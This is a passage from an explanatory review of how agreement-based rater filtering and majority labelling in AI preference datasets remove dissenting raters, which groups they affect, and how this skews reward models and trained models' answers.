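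Annotation teams can also check whether raters give the same answers when they see the same items again later. This check would distinguish dissenters from careless raters, but *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that teams rarely do it.

### Why repeated trimming doesn't stop

Filtering with a fixed cut-off of 70% stops once all the remaining raters score above it. A relative cut-off, such as the lowest tenth or anyone more than one standard deviation below the average, rises as low scorers are removed.

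In the worked example, the ten careful raters have an average score of 87.8% and a standard deviation of 14.4 points, so a cut-off one standard deviation below the average falls at 73.4% and removes the two dissenters. The other eight are equally good, but on 100 items their scores will differ by luck, for example 98, 97, 96, 95, 95, 94, 93 and 92. Applying the rule again to these eight gives a cut-off of about 93.1, which removes two more people. If the project repeats the rule three more times with the same scores, only the raters with 98 and 97 remain, and everyone removed after the first round was removed because of chance differences.

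*What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of labels for everyday sounds, applies this kind of trimming by removing annotators below a rising competence threshold until only one is left and disagreement is impossible. Overall agreement increased substantially when only the top annotators remained, although it did not increase for footsteps.

A relative rule can have the same problem within a single item. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) describes a dataset with five ratings per question. Its creators removed the rating furthest from the average if the distance was more than half a standard deviation. But unless all five ratings are identical, the furthest is at least about 0.9 standard deviations from the average, so any disagreement triggers the rule. Given ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, it removes the 4. The paper calculates agreement after this step and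 describes it as high.

*DynaSent* (2020), a dataset for judging the sentiment of sentences, used a more lenient fixed limit. After each batch, its creators removed workers who had disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time and collected new labels for the affected items. A dissenter who disagrees 41% of the time would not be removed under that limit. But the project also used a relative rule, keeping the labels from the workers who agreed most with the majority when an item had more than five labels. The creators thought the process mainly improved the labels, but acknowledged that they did not know exactly why some workers disagreed and that removing them could introduce bias.

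The ITU guidance has two safeguards against removing observers endlessly. One procedure rejects observers whose scores often fall far from the average in both directions, and according to a note, it should not be applied more than once to the same experiment. Another rejects observers whose scores correlate too weakly with the average. Its cut-off is one standard deviation below the typical correlation, but is capped at 0.85 for some types of test and 0.7 for others, so this procedure never rejects an observer whose correlation is above the cap, however closely the others agree.

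### When the confusion does little harm

A dissenter's score falls as the share of contested items, c, rises. In the worked example, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.9c. With 5% of items contested, that is 90.5%, well above a 70% cut-off. The expected score falls below 70% only when more than about 28% of items are contested. A relative cut-off protects dissenters less, because even a small gap in scores can put them at the bottom of the ranking.

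The result also depends on whether the same people keep disagreeing. Suppose that a different pair of the ten raters holds the minority view on each of the 40 contested items. Everyone then has an expected score of about 88%, and a 70% cut-off removes nobody. The minority answers can still disappear when the project merges the votes.

If all ten raters judge every item and the project keeps only the majority label, removing the two dissenters changes very little, since they would almost always have lost the vote anyway. Removing them has more effect when only three of the ten judge each item, because it eliminates the few votes they would have won. Both dissenters are assigned to the same item one time in 15, and if nobody makes a mistake, they outvote the third rater whenever that item is contested.

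A project that doesn't know how many of its items are contested can follow advice from research on video quality. In *Subject Screening*, Pinson (2015) contrasts experimenters who would rather lose some valid participants than keep an invalid one with psychologists who treat an unexplained difference as genuine. As a compromise, Pinson suggests analyzing the data with and without the low scorers and reporting any conclusions that differ. In the worked example, removing the low scorers would reduce support for the minority answer on the contested items from 23% to 5%.

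## Whom do agreement filters remove in real data?

The worked example gives the dissenter and the careless rater equal scores by design. Finding out whom a filter removes from a real project requires separate evidence of who was careless and information about who the raters are, which few datasets keep. Fleisig and colleagues had evidence of carelessness for the two datasets that met their requirements, and used those datasets to test the scoring methods directly.

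### Two datasets with flagged raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES-350, a set of chatbot safety ratings. In it, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns in the chatbot's last message. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe"; otherwise it was "safe" or "unsure." The team later flagged 19 raters (15%) as low quality.

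The other is a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. They answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale about their experiences of crowdwork, and the survey's creators flagged 40 of the workers (19%). Since the questions ask for personal opinions, an unusual answer isn't evidence of a mistake.

Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with MACE, CrowdTruth and average pairwise kappa, then removed progressively more of the lowest scorers. For comparison, they also removed raters at random. At each step, they measured how well the method separated flagged raters from the rest, how widely the remaining answers varied, and how much the average answer to each item differed from the average among unflagged raters.

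### When removing nobody is more accurate

Accuracy here means the share of raters classified correctly if everyone removed counts as careless and everyone kept counts as genuine. With nobody removed, accuracy is 85% for DICES (104 of 123 raters) and 81% for the survey (167 of 207 respondents). Removing a flagged rater adds one correct classification and removing a genuine rater subtracts one, so a cut beats this baseline only if more than half of the people it removes are flagged.

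The methods rarely beat the baseline. They were most accurate when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters, which in DICES means about two to five people. On DICES, kappa and MACE beat the baseline as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, while CrowdTruth quickly fell below it. On the survey, no method beat the baseline however many people it removed, so at least half of those removed were genuine in every case.

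Even if a project had known that DICES had 19 careless raters and had removed only the 19 lowest scorers, the results imply that at least ten of those removed would have been genuine.

This measure treats losing a genuine rater as being as bad as keeping a careless one. A project that can easily recruit replacements might accept the losses, provided the remaining answers still represent the genuine raters. But filtering also moved the average answers away from the genuine raters' averages. On the survey, the averages changed little until the methods had removed about 5% of raters. On DICES, CrowdTruth increased the error much faster than the other methods did. Some drift is unavoidable because an average over fewer people is less precise, and random removal eventually increased the error too. The results were less clear on a measure that compares the whole distribution of answers, which eventually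 worsened on the survey but fluctuated widely on DICES.

CrowdTruth also narrowed the range of opinion fastest. Fleisig and colleagues measured this partly with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer to an item and highest when answers are spread evenly across the options. All three methods generally lowered entropy, but MACE and kappa lowered it less than CrowdTruth did. Removing people who click at random would also narrow the range, so whether the narrowing is harmful depends on how careless raters actually behave.

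### Careless raters who repeat themselves

Most flagged raters resembled genuine ones in both their scores and how much their answers varied. The rest stood out because their answers varied unusually little, whereas careless raters are usually pictured as clicking at random. Someone who wants to finish quickly may find it easier to press "no" every time.

In DICES, just over 60% of the unflagged raters' overall ratings are "safe," so a rater who always answered "safe" would match another rater about that often. Two genuine raters match slightly less often, about 57% of the time, judging by their Krippendorff's alpha of around 0.17.

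To see how much this matters, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real careless raters with simulated ones. Some always gave the dataset's most common answer, and others answered at random.

| | Always the most common answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | MACE identified them perfectly; CrowdTruth and kappa did worse than removing nobody | All three methods beat removing nobody |
| Mechanical Turk survey | All three methods did worse than removing nobody | All three methods beat removing nobody |

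MACE failed on the survey because the same answer was the most common one for most questions. MACE treated that answer as correct, so a simulated rater who always gave it appeared perfectly competent, while genuine raters with varied opinions appeared less competent.

The result for kappa is harder to explain. A rater who always gives one answer has a kappa of zero with anyone whose answers vary, because the correction for chance cancels all of their agreement. That should put the rater near the bottom of the ranking. But when two raters both always give the same answer, their kappa is zero divided by zero, so the result may depend on how the software handled those pairs. With the real careless raters in DICES, kappa performed about as well as MACE.

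These methods may work better on preference comparisons. If the software shuffles the order of the responses, someone who always clicks the first one is in effect choosing at random, and all three methods are best at detecting random answers.

### How reliable are the flags?

These experiments depend on accurate flags, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some may be wrong. In DICES, the flags are also partly based on disagreement, the behavior being tested. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that the team looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same response repeatedly, or took an unusually short or long time. Someone then inspected the suspected raters' answers before removing any raters.

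The first criterion favors agreement-based methods on DICES, because some raters may have been flagged partly for disagreeing. This makes the methods' poor results beyond the first few removals more striking. For the same reason, some of the 19 could be dissenters, although the manual inspection was meant to prevent this.

The second criterion weakens the finding that careless raters repeat the same answer. If the team flagged people partly for doing so, some flagged raters would inevitably show this pattern. It was clearest in DICES, where this criterion applied. The more secure finding is that most flagged raters' labels did not distinguish them from genuine raters, even when the flags partly depended on those labels.

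The evidence is also limited to two datasets, as the paper acknowledges. In both, every rater answered every item, whereas most projects have only a few raters per item and therefore less evidence about each rater. Neither dataset contains preference comparisons.

### Who disagrees with the majority?

Majority labels can represent some raters much better than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how closely raters agreed with the majority label in eight tasks: detecting hate speech, judging sentiment, and recognizing six emotions in text. For "joy," most raters agreed with the majority to a similar degree. For "disgust," 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. In the sentiment data, more than 450 of the 1,481 raters had very low agreement.

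The paper does not try to separate careless raters from dissenters, but it does test whether scores differ between social groups in the sentiment data, where raters had reported their own race, politics and gender. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Political moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but these differences were not significant, and neither was the difference between men and women.

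The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (the standard deviation was 0.26 for White raters and 0.27 for Black raters). But if scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a filter with a cut-off at 0.2 would remove about 20% of White raters and 26% of Black raters.

The evidence for the gap itself has limits. Each person rated only about 40 texts on average, so individual scores are imprecise. The reported test implies 2,390 data points, far more than the 1,481 raters in the dataset, and the paper does not explain the difference. The analysis also left out groups with fewer than 50 members, so the results don't cover the smallest minorities, such as the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander raters.

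### Is the consensus Western, White and male?

In their 2026 review, Munir and colleagues make the stronger claim that consensus "typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective" because the majority group's answers overwrite those of marginalized groups. The sentiment data support only part of this, since they show a modest gap by race and no significant gap by gender. The review also reports an experiment in which changing the makeup of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxicity, but this doesn't show which group's views usually prevail.

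Which raters an agreement filter removes can depend on the makeup of the pool. In one conversation from DICES, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree," and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of 104 raters considered this unsafe, including 70% of Black raters but only 36% of White raters. Most White raters therefore disagreed with the majority in this deliberately diverse pool. In a pool with four White raters for every Black rater, the same rates would mean that only about 43% considered it unsafe, and the Black raters would probably have the lower agreement scores.

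*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compared groups across all of DICES, using the 104 unflagged raters. It measured chance-corrected agreement between each group's members and everyone outside the group. White raters had the lowest agreement with outsiders of any racial group (0.159) and Latine raters the highest (0.189). When it combined each group's ratings into a single vote, the White vote again matched everyone else's vote least well. This is the opposite of what the claim about a White consensus implies, at least for a balanced pool.

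The choice of measure can change the ranking, however. White raters had the highest agreement with outsiders on a measure that compares the distributions of answers without correcting for chance. Most ratings in DICES were "safe," and White men were especially likely to give that answer, choosing it almost three times as often as "unsafe." This raises their agreement score on an uncorrected measure. Two agreement filters that use different measures could therefore remove different people.

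Agreement differed more across combinations of race and gender than across either alone. Asian women's agreement with other raters was only 0.134, and White women's was 0.152. Asian women also agreed little with each other (0.073), so they did not share an alternative view. With only nine Asian women and sixteen White women, a few individuals could account for much of the result.

*GRASP* also covers D3, a dataset in which about 4,300 people from eight world regions judged whether social media posts were offensive. Here the evidence for a Western consensus is mixed:

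| Region | Agreement with raters from other regions |
|---|---|
| Arab culture | 0.113 |
| Latin America | 0.112 |
| Western Europe | 0.111 |
| North America | 0.110 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.104 |
| Oceania | 0.103 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.099 |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | 0.087 |

Raters from the Sinosphere and the Indian cultural sphere agreed with others significantly less than chance would explain, so an agreement filter would probably affect them most. But raters from Arab countries and Latin America agreed with outsiders about as much as North Americans and Western Europeans did. Every region had roughly the same number of raters, however. In a project that hired mostly North Americans, their agreement with each other would count for much more, and the result could be closer to what Munir and colleagues describe.

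Whom a filter removes also depends on whose answers serve as the reference. Google's safety experts also labeled the DICES conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe"; the reverse happened in only 4%. A rater who often chooses "unsafe" would therefore tend to score better against the experts' labels than against the crowd's.

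### Who was actually removed?

Direct evidence on the social makeup of excluded raters is very thin. All of the results above concern who agrees with whom, from which one can only infer who would fail a filter. DICES allows a more direct look, because Aroyo and colleagues give the makeup of the pool before and after removing the 19 flagged raters. Subtracting one from the other gives the following:

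| Group | Original raters | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |

The team removed White and Black raters at similar rates, and men almost three times as often as women. If the 19 raters had been removed at random, a gender gap at least this unusual would occur only about 3% of the time. None of the removed raters was Latine, which is also unusual, but one such result is less surprising among five racial groups. The two papers on DICES give conflicting age breakdowns for the remaining raters, so subtracting them from the original pool does not reliably show the ages of those removed.

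The gender gap has at least two plausible explanations. A larger share of the men may have worked carelessly, or the criteria may have caught some careful men, for instance because someone who sincerely considers nearly every conversation safe can give the same ratings as someone who isn't reading. The counts can't distinguish these explanations. Nor do the counts show what an agreement filter alone would have done, because the team also used timing and manual inspection.

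A newer dataset could support a better test. For *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google recruited people in equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and asked them how harmful AI-generated images were. They used attention checks to identify low-quality raters and left them out of the main results, which cover 637 raters, but kept their answers in the released data. Other researchers could apply an agreement filter and compare the people it removes with those who failed the checks.

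The main results suggest that Black raters might be at risk of removal. They agreed with one another 1.12 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, and the ratio was 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Inattentive raters would have no reason to agree with each other in particular, so this pattern suggests a shared view. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater was 0.57.

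Most projects do not publish enough information to check, even roughly, whom their filters removed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers often leave out raters' social backgrounds. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets about the quality of arguments, found three whose creators had excluded raters for being inconsistent with other raters. The review found information about crowdworkers' backgrounds for only eight datasets.

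Some projects may also remove too few people for any social pattern to emerge. Filtering raters by MACE competence scores removed one person from POPQUORN, a dataset that Fleisig and colleagues considered.

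## How much disagreement in preference data is error, and how much is taste or value?

An agreement filter mainly removes errors if most disagreement comes from mistakes, but it mainly narrows the range of opinion if most disagreement comes from taste or values. The most direct evidence for preference data comes from *Diverging Preferences*, for which Zhang and colleagues read pairs of responses that raters had disagreed about and recorded the likely reasons.

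The researchers used the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. For MultiPref, 189 people recruited through the online research platform Prolific compared responses directly. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US crowdworkers scored responses individually for helpfulness, so the researchers inferred preferences from the gap between two responses' scores. A one-point gap counted as a slight preference, and a gap of two or more points counted as a clear one.

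A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who clearly preferred it. The two projects asked different questions, so these figures don't show which set of prompts was more divisive.

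The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, then used 50 new pairs from each for the agreement check described earlier. Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
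| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are imprecise because the samples are small. If the 38% for length comes from 100 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from 29% to 48%, and the range is wider for 50 pairs. The difference between the datasets in the share of errors could easily be due to chance, but the absence of safety refusals from HelpSteer2 probably isn't.

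### Taste in general chat, values in particular prompts

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and format was among the next most common. When asked to compare the hot pots of two Chinese cities, one model wrote a numbered list and another used headings. When asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky," two models wrote different nonsense verse. Someone who had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" got one explanation that mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and another that was less technical. Careful people could plausibly choose either response in each case.

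Length contributed to disagreement in about 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs (44% of the 24% that diverged). An agreement filter applied to general chat data will therefore remove many disagreements about response length and layout. The people who lose out might be, for instance, those who like short answers rather than those with unusual moral views. This is an inference, since the HelpSteer2 filter used the spread of scores for each response and would not have removed exactly the pairs that Zhang and colleagues coded.

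Conflicts over values depend much more on the choice of prompts. Safety refusals contributed to 16% of diverging pairs in MultiPref, or about 6% of all its pairs. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from a collection that Anthropic built to train models to be harmless. By contrast, more than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues also told HelpSteer2's raters to flag unsafe content. Both choices would have reduced safety disputes in the data.

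Even on sensitive prompts, raters often disagreed about how the model should refuse rather than whether it should. Among the MultiPref pairs on which raters' preferences diverged, those with two refusals were four times as common as those with one refusal and one compliant answer. One prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. One response was that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other was an apology with a correction of the assumption. Two raters could both reject the premise and still prefer different responses because of their tone.

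### Errors by models and errors by raters

The figures of 14% and 24% for errors refer to mistakes in the models' responses, such as invented facts or garbled output, that some raters missed or considered minor. None of the ten causes covers a rater who pressed the wrong key or didn't read the responses.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. Their coding makes this plausible but can't establish it. Two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, format or detail, so a reader can find a reasonable explanation for a dissenting vote even if the rater clicked at random. Coding pairs on which raters agreed would be one way to test this. If those pairs differed in length just as often, length would be a less convincing explanation for the disagreements.

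A count of split votes can't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. Suppose four raters have identical preferences, but each accidentally records the opposite choice 12% of the time. Their votes will split on about 40% of pairs (1 − 0.88⁴), close to the 39% in MultiPref. This doesn't mean that MultiPref's raters made that many mistakes. Separating error from opinion requires information about how each rater behaves over time.

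### Raters who disagree with themselves

Repeat consistency, or how often a rater gives the same judgment when shown the same item again, indicates how much agreement to expect between people who think alike. If raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time, two raters with the same leanings on every item will also agree about 80% of the time. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If their repeat consistency had been 80%, raters' inconsistency with themselves would explain about 20 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement, and differences between raters would explain only the other seven. The 80% is only an illustration, because few preference datasets measure repeat consistency.

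Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that instability is common and that many of the responses developers collect are not genuine preferences. They draw on two ideas from research on surveys and decisions.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but gives one anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964. When he compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times, he found low correlations on several issues.

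A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others found that people may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher numerical rating. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Constructed preferences reveal something about what people care about, but they may change with the wording of the question.

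Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries rated chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts, or to responses to similar prompts, and called a gap of at least 15 points inconsistent.

| | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's rate of inconsistency |
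|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM rates are hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so in the others the person may have been rating a better or worse answer. The appendix gives a much higher rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The median of 56.4% appears to come from this larger pool, where the rate barely changes as the prompts become more alike, from 54.0% at the loosest threshold to 54.8% for the closest matches. If people were contradicting themselves about the same content, closer matches should produce fewer conflicts. Differences between the responses probably explain many of these gaps.

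The PluriHarms figure combines seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, one prompt was arguably more harmful than the other, so different ratings were appropriate. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, and people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. These three pairs are better evidence than the combined figure that wording affects judgments, although a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

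### Forty-four repeated ratings

The strictest test used cases from PRISM in which the same person had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, more than once. The researchers found 44 cases with a gap of at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. They then classified each case by its most likely explanation:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
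| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections, rated 63 and 85 |

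In the first example, the person typed "Hello" and the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help. It is hard to think of an opinion about AI that would explain scores of 10, 50 and 100 for that exchange. Varying scores are easier to explain for the neutral answer about West, because a reader could see it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

These cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers chose them for their large gaps. Classifying them also took a good deal of judgment, since one criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but their criteria made that result likely. Only four cases concerned contested values, and none of these counted as a non-attitude.

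Carelessness could also explain some of the gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks, but someone who passes a check can still stop paying attention when rating a greeting. The distinction between carelessness and non-attitudes may not matter much for filtering in these cases, since neither reflects a view worth preserving.

A more serious limitation is that all this evidence comes from numerical ratings. Someone who scores everything 20 points higher on a good day is inconsistent by this measure but would still rank two responses the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably reflect stable preferences. They also note that an unstable choice can be informative. A person who picks A over B in three of four contexts has a weak preference for A, and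 a reward model can reasonably learn from it.

### When both responses are acceptable

Forcing raters to choose between two responses can make them appear to disagree when they don't. A five-to-five split could come from ten raters who would be happy with either response, or from five who strongly object to the first and five who strongly object to the second.

Asking whether each response is acceptable separates the two situations. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 participants in Malaysia. The researchers used topics from Malaysian online discussions to generate prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three model-written responses to each prompt. They could accept any number, including none, and gave a short reason for each judgment.

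For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority. Individual participants accepted more than one response on 225 of 321 occasions (70%). If they had been forced to choose on those occasions, the data would have shown them rejecting a response they considered acceptable.

The 79% figure shows that people often accept several answers, but not that distinct cultural perspectives lie behind them. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-accepted responses. The models also sometimes gave similar, cautious responses, which would make it easier to accept more than one.

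The participants' written reasons give some evidence of distinct perspectives. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted another that weighed moral principle against career obligations. But with only 20 participants and three judges per prompt, the study can't show how common such cases are in Malaysia or elsewhere.

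Chua and colleagues emphasize the opposite danger, that a forced choice can make people seem to agree on one best answer because it always produces a winner. In their data, 41% of prompts had no single most accepted response. Both problems arise because a forced choice doesn't record how much the rater minds the alternative. MultiPref reduces the problem by letting raters choose a tie or a slight preference, while HelpSteer3-Preference offers the slight preference but no tie.

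### Differences between groups

Some disagreement follows social lines. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, which they later used to train models. Each person judged five responses for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. After accounting for the other characteristics they measured, the researchers found several differences:

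- Men rated responses as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated them as 41% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did.

These percentages probably describe changes in the odds of giving a higher rating, since they come from a regression for ordered categories. If so, the differences are smaller than they sound. If half of women rated a response above some point on the toxicity scale, 18% lower odds for men would mean that 45% of men did. If half of White participants rated a response above some point for emotional awareness, 44% higher odds for Black participants would mean that 59% of them did.

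The researchers tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity affected ratings of all five qualities, and found significant differences in seven of the 20 combinations. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. If group membership explained most of the disagreement, these values would be much closer to 1. Across the whole sample, participants gave different ratings to about 85% of responses, but that figure treats even "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings.

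The study is also a poor guide to group differences in ordinary chat. All the prompts concerned gender, and the researchers generated the responses with a model without safety filtering, chosen because it would produce problematic answers.

### Why groups predict individuals poorly

A real difference between groups can predict very little about a particular person. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. In the sentiment data described earlier, the gap between White and Black raters in how often they agree with the majority explains at most about 1% of the variation between individuals.

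Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help predict individual judgments. They trained models to predict which online comments each of 5,002 people would consider toxic. One model learned only from each person's other labels. A second also had components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components, but the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

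Grouping people by their real demographics improved predictions of their labels no more than grouping them at random. On a 100-point accuracy measure, predictions of women's labels scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. None of the differences between models was statistically significant for any group. But the models already had examples of each person's labels, which could reflect whatever influence demographics had. The researchers also note that group membership might matter more for comments about the groups themselves.

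Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later addressed the first of these limitations in *Beyond Demographics* by also testing predictions for people the model had never seen. They combined five datasets with 2,614 raters, including DICES-350 and the sentiment data. They then trained a language model to predict ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

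For raters who appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number made no substantial difference. For new raters, demographics barely improved the predictions over using the text alone.

The small benefit for known raters came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the dataset. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

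Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting 2023 paper by Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse. The 2025 study also used only raters from the United States, and its four characteristics leave out religion, culture and much else that could shape someone's values. Still, the results suggest that checking a pool's demographic balance is not enough, because a filter could leave the proportions of men, women and ethnic groups unchanged while removing most of the people with unusual preferences.

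### The mix by type of prompt

No study has measured how much of the disagreement in a single preference dataset comes from carelessness, unstable judgment, taste and value, so there are no reliable overall percentages. The likely mix varies with the prompt.

On factual and technical questions, much of the disagreement probably comes from mistakes. Errors in responses were a factor in about 6% of all pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The dissenting rater may be right in these cases. If one person notices an invented fact and three don't, an agreement filter will remove the most useful vote.

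Raters have little to form an opinion about in greetings, thanks and other routine exchanges. Their disagreements there are mostly noise, or come from a forced choice between two acceptable responses, so removing them loses little.

Much of general chat data consists of open-ended requests for explanations, advice or creative writing, where taste is the most likely reason for disagreement. An unknown share of the dissenting votes will still be careless or unstable. Some prompts also have more than one reasonable interpretation, which contributed to about a fifth of diverging pairs in both datasets. A rater who chose the less popular interpretation may not have unusual preferences.

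Values matter most on prompts that raise questions of safety, politics or identity. Zhang and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests. Of these, 21 involved disputes over whether to comply or refuse, whereas such disputes had contributed to only about 5% of diverging pairs in the two preference datasets. But the WildBench disagreements are predicted, and the reactor example shows that judgments about dangerous requests can depend heavily on wording. A lone dissenting vote on such a prompt may therefore reflect a firm moral conviction, or a reaction to one alarming phrase that the same person would not have again the next day.

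## What do filtering and majority labels do to the reward model and the model trained on it?

In one of the contested items from the ten-rater example, eight raters prefer a refusal, two prefer a direct answer, and each records the opposite of their preference 5% of the time. A randomly chosen vote favors the refusal with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learned this probability exactly would score the refusal ln(0.77/0.23), or 1.21 points, above the direct answer.

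Keeping only the majority label widens the gap. Suppose a project draws three raters per item from a large pool with the same mix of views. The majority prefers the refusal with probability 0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.87, so the gap grows to 1.86.

| What the project keeps | Share of labels favoring the refusal | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Majority label from three raters | 0.87 | 1.86 |
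| Majority label from five raters | 0.92 | 2.40 |
| Every vote, after removing the dissenters | 0.95 | 2.94 |

Paying for more raters makes the majority labels more one-sided. If all ten raters vote on every contested item, the refusal wins about 199 times in 200 and the gap exceeds 5 points, even though two of the ten still want the direct answer.

Real reward models don't learn each proportion exactly, because they generalize across prompts and training usually stops before they fit every label. The sizes of the gaps are therefore only approximate, but their direction should hold.

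### From scores to behavior

Reinforcement learning trades high scores against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model. A number β sets the strength of that penalty. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the well-known solution to this trade-off:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model writes response y, r(y) is the response's score, and π(y) is the probability that a perfectly trained model writes it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common method without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same solution.

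Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the refusal and the direct answer, and ignore all other responses. The trained model would then give the direct answer this often:

| What the project keeps | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 23% | 8% | 1 time in 177,000 |
| Majority label from three raters | 13% | 2% | 1 time in 120 million |
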